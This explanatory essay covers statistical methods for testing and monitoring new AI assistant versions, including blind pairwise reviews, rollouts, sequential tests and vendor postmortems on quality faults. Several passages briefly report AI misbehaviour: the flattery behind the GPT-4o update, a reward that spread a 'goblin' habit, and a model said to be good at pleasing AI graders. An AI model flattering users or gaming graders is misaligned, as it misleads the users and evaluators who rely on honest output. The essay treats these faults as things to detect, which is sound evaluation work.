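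Expert reviewers' objections to a new version are often vague, as those of OpenAI's testers were before the GPT-4o update. A company can test such an objection instead of choosing between it and the good scores. The reviewer first writes down the concern and gives examples. A second expert then reads 40 pairs of replies, one from each version, with the version names hidden, and picks the reply in each pair that is worse in the way the reviewer described. If the expert picks the new version's reply at least 26 times, the company holds the launch until it understands why. A new version that is no worse would fail this test by chance about 4% of the time. If the new version's reply is worse in three-quarters of pairs, the test detects the problem about 95% of the time.

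Forty pairs are too few to reveal rare faults reliably, so the decision must also depend on how severe the suspected fault is. If the reviewer is concerned that B sometimes encourages customers to do something dangerous, one confirmed example should be enough to block the launch. If the concern is a slightly irritating tone, and the second expert can't find it, the company can reasonably release B to a small share of customers and measure the tone during that release.

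### Running both versions on live traffic

The safest live check is a shadow test, in which A answers customers while B receives the same messages and its replies go only to a log. This shows whether B crashes, how long it takes, what it costs and how often it disagrees with A on current requests. It can't show how customers would react to B, because they see only A's replies. After the first reply, the messages B receives are customers' responses to A.

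A gradual rollout shows B's replies to real customers while limiting the damage. Suppose the company handles 100,000 chats a day and gives B 1% of them. If B doubles the crash rate from 2% to 4%, about 40 of those 1,000 chats will crash instead of 20, an increase that would rarely happen by chance. But a fault that affects one chat in 5,000 probably won't appear that day.

Changing the traffic split during a rollout can make a worse version look better. In this example, Saturday's customers have easier problems, and version B is two points worse on both days.

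| | Chats on A | Success under A | Chats on B | Success under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday, 1% on B | 99,000 | 60% | 1,000 | 58% |
| Saturday, 50% on B | 50,000 | 80% | 50,000 | 78% |
| Both days together | 149,000 | 66.7% | 51,000 | 77.6% |

B appears to lead by 11 points because almost all of its chats came from Saturday. The company should compare the versions within each day, or analyse only the period when the split stayed the same.

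Once the rollout reaches a fixed split, it can serve as a live experiment, with the guardrails and sample sizes the company set beforehand. The company should check the group sizes before it reads any other result. Suppose it planned to split customers equally, but its records show 10,300 on A and 9,700 on B. That split is more than four standard deviations from even, so something is wrong. B may have crashed for 600 customers before the system recorded them. If 58% of the recorded B customers had their problem solved, compared with 56% on A, B seems two points better, but counting the 600 missing customers as failures brings B down to 54.6%. No statistical test on the recorded customers' outcomes would reveal that customers were missing.

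The company can also run an A/A test, which splits customers at random and gives both groups version A. About 5% of metrics should then differ significantly at the 5% level. If 20% do, it is probably underestimating the noise, for example by treating several chats from one customer as independent.

An experiment can also miss harm that spreads between the groups. Suppose B hands more chats to human staff, and the wait grows from five minutes to eight. Customers on A wait in the same queue, so both groups become less satisfied and the comparison shows little difference. Giving B to some regions and A to others, each with its own staff, would reveal the harm, although the company would need many regions to rule out chance.

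### Novelty effects and repeated looks

Some customers explore a new assistant because it is new, and others dislike it until they get used to it. To detect these effects, the company can track a fixed set of customers from the day each one first used B. A gain that falls from six points in the first week to one point in the fourth probably came from novelty. Comparing first chats with fifth chats would be less reliable, because only some customers have a fifth chat, and fewer will need one if the new version solves problems well.

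It is hard to wait four weeks when a dashboard shows the result every morning, but stopping at the first significant result makes a false positive more likely, because each look is another chance for random variation to cross the threshold. At the 5% significance level, five evenly spaced looks raise the chance of a false positive to 14%, and hourly looks for a week raise it to around 40%.

Sequential tests fix this by demanding stronger evidence at each look. One widely used design for five looks, called O'Brien–Fleming, requires these values of $z$:

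| Share of the data collected | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ needed to stop | 4.56 | 3.23 | 2.63 | 2.28 | 2.04 |

Across all five looks, the chance of a false positive is 5%. The early limits are so strict that only a dramatic result ends the experiment in the first days, when novelty is also strongest. Because of this strictness, the last limit is barely above the usual 1.96, and the company needs only about 3% more customers than for a single test. The alternative Pocock method uses a limit of 2.41 at every look. It can end the experiment sooner, but needs about 23% more customers than a single test if the experiment runs to the end. Teams that want to look whenever they like can use a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals that all hold at once with 95% confidence.

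The rule for stopping because of harm can require less evidence than the rule for declaring success, because a false alarm that restores A for a day loses the company only that day, while a missed fault harms every customer on B. I expect most teams would accept several false alarms a year in exchange for faster rollbacks, but not several a week, because engineers soon ignore an alarm that is usually wrong.

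### Keeping some customers on the old version

Even a well-run experiment ends after a few weeks, so it can't detect a loss of trust that builds up over months. The random group that the company keeps on A for six months to check its proxy can reveal such a loss, and can also be used to check the combined effect of several releases. Suppose the company launches six updates in half a year, and each experiment showed a one-point gain in lasting resolution. If customers with all six are only three points ahead of the group still on A, half of the expected gain is missing. Luck may have inflated the results of the updates that the company chose to launch, some gains may have faded, or two updates may have solved the same problems. The comparison doesn't show which of these happened, so the company would have to remove updates one at a time to find out.

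When the six months are over, moving everyone to B provides one more test. If customers who used B all along still behave differently from those who have just received it, the difference comes from what the long-term users learned. For example, they may have stopped asking the assistant billing questions because B used to get them wrong.

The old version needs maintenance for all that time, and both groups must get security fixes. Customers also move between the groups when they open new accounts or share a computer. If a fifth of the comparison group has been using B, a true difference of one point will be measured as 0.8 points. The company also shouldn't keep anyone on a version it knows is harmful just to complete the comparison.

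### Faults that averages hide

After a full release, most monitoring consists of averages over all traffic. Suppose a fault halves an 80% success rate for 2% of chats. The average falls by

$$0.02 \times (80 - 40) = 0.8 \text{ points}$$

Suppose a fault affects 200 of a company's 10,000 daily chats, and about 80 of those 200 succeed instead of 160. Chance alone often moves the daily average by as much as this fault does, but the drop is obvious if the company looks at the 200 chats separately. It therefore needs to record details that might distinguish them, such as the server, app version, language and conversation length.

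Between August and early September 2025, three such faults affected Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic. None of them involved a change to the model itself. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces them to the systems that run it:

- From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread its traffic made it much worse, and in the worst hour, two days later, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.
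- On 25 August, a faulty setting on some servers made very unlikely tokens likely. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
- In late August, new code for selecting tokens exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs for the chips. The system sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether. The same request could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the result.

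A fault that affected 0.8% of requests would lower an 80% success rate by only 0.64 points, even if it ruined every affected answer. But about 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each message had an independent 0.8% risk, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong kind. In practice the errors were clustered, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. Some people therefore got many bad answers in a row while others saw nothing wrong, which made the complaints look contradictory.

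Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and canary releases. It says the evaluations were too noisy and missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported, and the company had no clear way to match complaints with recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since built tests that better distinguish a working system from a broken one, and said it would run quality tests continuously on production systems. Continuous production testing seems more important, because even a sensitive test can't detect a routing fault if it never reaches the wrong server.

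Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a different set of problems, from spring 2026. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. Its tests had already shown that this made results slightly worse and waits much shorter, but it misjudged how much users would mind the worse results. It reversed the change on 7 April.

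The second change, on 26 March, was meant to delete the model's old reasoning just once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, it kept deleting the reasoning at every later turn, so Claude no longer had a record of why it was doing things. Code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff did not catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce internally. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

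On 16 April, Anthropic instructed the model to keep text between actions to 25 words and final answers, usually, to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After complaints, engineers removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. A drop that small is easy to miss. If it was three percentage points on a 500-task test, and the two versions had different results on 60 tasks, $z$ is only 1.9. With twice as many tasks, it would be 2.7.

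Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague, general decline. Anthropic responded by having more of its staff use the public version, testing every change to the instructions on each model, and adding gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that might reduce quality.

Some faults don't lower any score. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update to an outage report in which the bug was in the assistant's personality. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1, mostly in metaphors. User complaints about an overfamiliar tone led to the first check, and one researcher asked for it to include goblins.

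OpenAI found the source by breaking the results down by group. Replies in an optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as common there as elsewhere. OpenAI then found that a reward for the Nerdy style favoured replies with goblins or gremlins in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. The habit had also spread to replies without that personality, so retiring the personality didn't fully solve the problem. GPT-5.5, which had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 even without the Nerdy setting. A more harmful habit, such as giving bad financial advice, could spread the same way if it were rewarded.

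### Testing complaints of decline

In both of Anthropic's cases, users noticed trouble before the company's tests detected it. But complaints of decline follow most launches, and they can rise for reasons unrelated to quality. If the number of users grows by half, so will the number of complaints, even if each user is as happy as before. People also give a new model harder tasks, and someone who reads that it has got worse will start to notice its mistakes.

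A surge of complaints after a launch is weak evidence of a fault if surges are also common after sound launches. Suppose one launch in ten has a serious fault, and general complaints, such as that Claude "got dumber", surge after 90% of faulty launches but also after 60% of sound ones. A surge then raises the chance of a fault only from 10% to 14%. Specific reports, such as Thai characters in the middle of a reply, are much better evidence. If several users independently describe the same symptom after 50% of faulty launches and 5% of sound ones, their reports raise the chance from 10% to 53%.

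OpenAI investigated such a surge in autumn 2025, after it launched a new model for its coding tool, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that neither staff use nor the main product metrics had shown a problem. The team moved all OpenAI employees to the same setup as customers and changed the feedback command so that engineers could trace a complaint to the exact hardware. It reran its tests on many versions of the tool and on each type of hardware. It also fitted models to predict hourly user retention from details such as the app version, time of day and server.

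The team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and the retention models also gave some evidence of this, so OpenAI removed that hardware. A bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Tests confirmed that the model got worse each time it summarised a long conversation to make room for more, and a growing share of sessions involved such summaries. Some users therefore did get worse results, even though the model hadn't changed.

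A customer who rents a model can test for decline without access to the provider's records:

1. Before any complaints, choose about 300 tasks and freeze the instructions, tools and grading method.
2. Run each task several times a month through the same route that real users take, and save the answers.
3. Run the same tasks on control models.
4. Compare the change in the rented model's score with the changes in the controls.

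The controls show where a drop comes from. A good pair is another model from the same provider and a downloaded model run on the customer's own hardware.

| Rented model | Same provider's other model | Downloaded model | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down 6 points | No change | No change | The rented model or its settings |
| Down 6 points | Down 6 points | No change | The provider's servers |
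| Down 6 points | Down 6 points | Down 6 points | The tasks, tools or grader |

Comparing the model only with the provider's other model would be a mistake. The fault that produced stray characters in 2025 affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so if a customer had compared two of them, both scores could have dropped and the test could have seemed to be the problem. If all three scores fall, the customer can regrade last month's saved answers. If those also score lower than before, the grader has changed.

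With 300 tasks and five runs of each, the margin of error might be about 2.3 points for one model's change in score and 3.2 points for the difference between two models' changes. A six-point fall would then be real, but if a control model fell by 4.5 points over the same period, the remaining 1.5 points could easily be noise.

Fixed tasks miss some faults. A fault in 0.25% of answers would appear about four times in those 1,500 runs and hardly move the average, so it is better to search the answers for the symptom. Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before it deploys a change. If every task begins a new session, no number of runs will reveal a bug that starts after an hour of inactivity. The customer should add tasks that reproduce the problems people complained about.

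These tests are most useful when a provider announces an efficiency change. On 12 July, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that the company was rolling out changes to make GPT-5.6 Sol more efficient, so that customers' allowances would last longer, and that he would share the exact impact later. A more efficient system can produce the same answers at lower cost, or it can save money by thinking less, as Claude Code did at its lower default. A customer with a month of saved results could find out which had happened within a day.

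Complaint sites and the web pages of monitoring vendors can help in deciding what to test, but neither can show that a model got worse. Satisfied users rarely post, and companies that sell monitoring tools benefit when customers worry. A postmortem from the model's provider is better evidence because the provider has the records, though it has a reputation to protect.

Some complaints are about what the model is like to work with, and there may be no bug to find. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports mostly negative reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted. Mowshowitz also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader would like. This is one writer's collection of opinions, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the launch that the company had more work to do on making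 its models nice to work with. Rerunning the old benchmarks wouldn't settle a complaint like this, because the model does well on them. The company would need to have people try the model on their own ordinary tasks and ask whether they got what they had asked for.

### Matching the pattern to the next test

When two measures disagree, the kind of disagreement narrows down the causes. The table gives the test that would most quickly separate them.

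| What the company finds | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Offline scores up, live results down | Stored chats differ from current requests, the grader misses faults, or the live system is slow or broken | Replay last week's chats through both versions on the production system, and have staff grade the replies without knowing the version |
| Ratings up, return visits down | Flattery or false promises, or problems solved so well that customers don't need to return | Have experts check the best-rated answers, and see whether the customers who stopped returning also cancelled |
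| Average up, one group down | Negative flips concentrated in that group, or chance after checking many groups | Run both versions on new chats from that group and apply McNemar's test |
| Live gain shrinks over several weeks | Novelty, or trust that customers lose slowly | Follow customers from their first day on the new version, against a group that stays on the old one |
| Live gain, but unequal group sizes | Missing records, often from crashes | Find the missing customers before reading any other metric |
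| Averages flat, specific complaints up | A fault in a small share of traffic | Split results by server, app version and type of session, and reproduce the reported cases |
| Fixed-task scores down for every model | A change in the tasks, tools or grader | Grade the old saved answers again |
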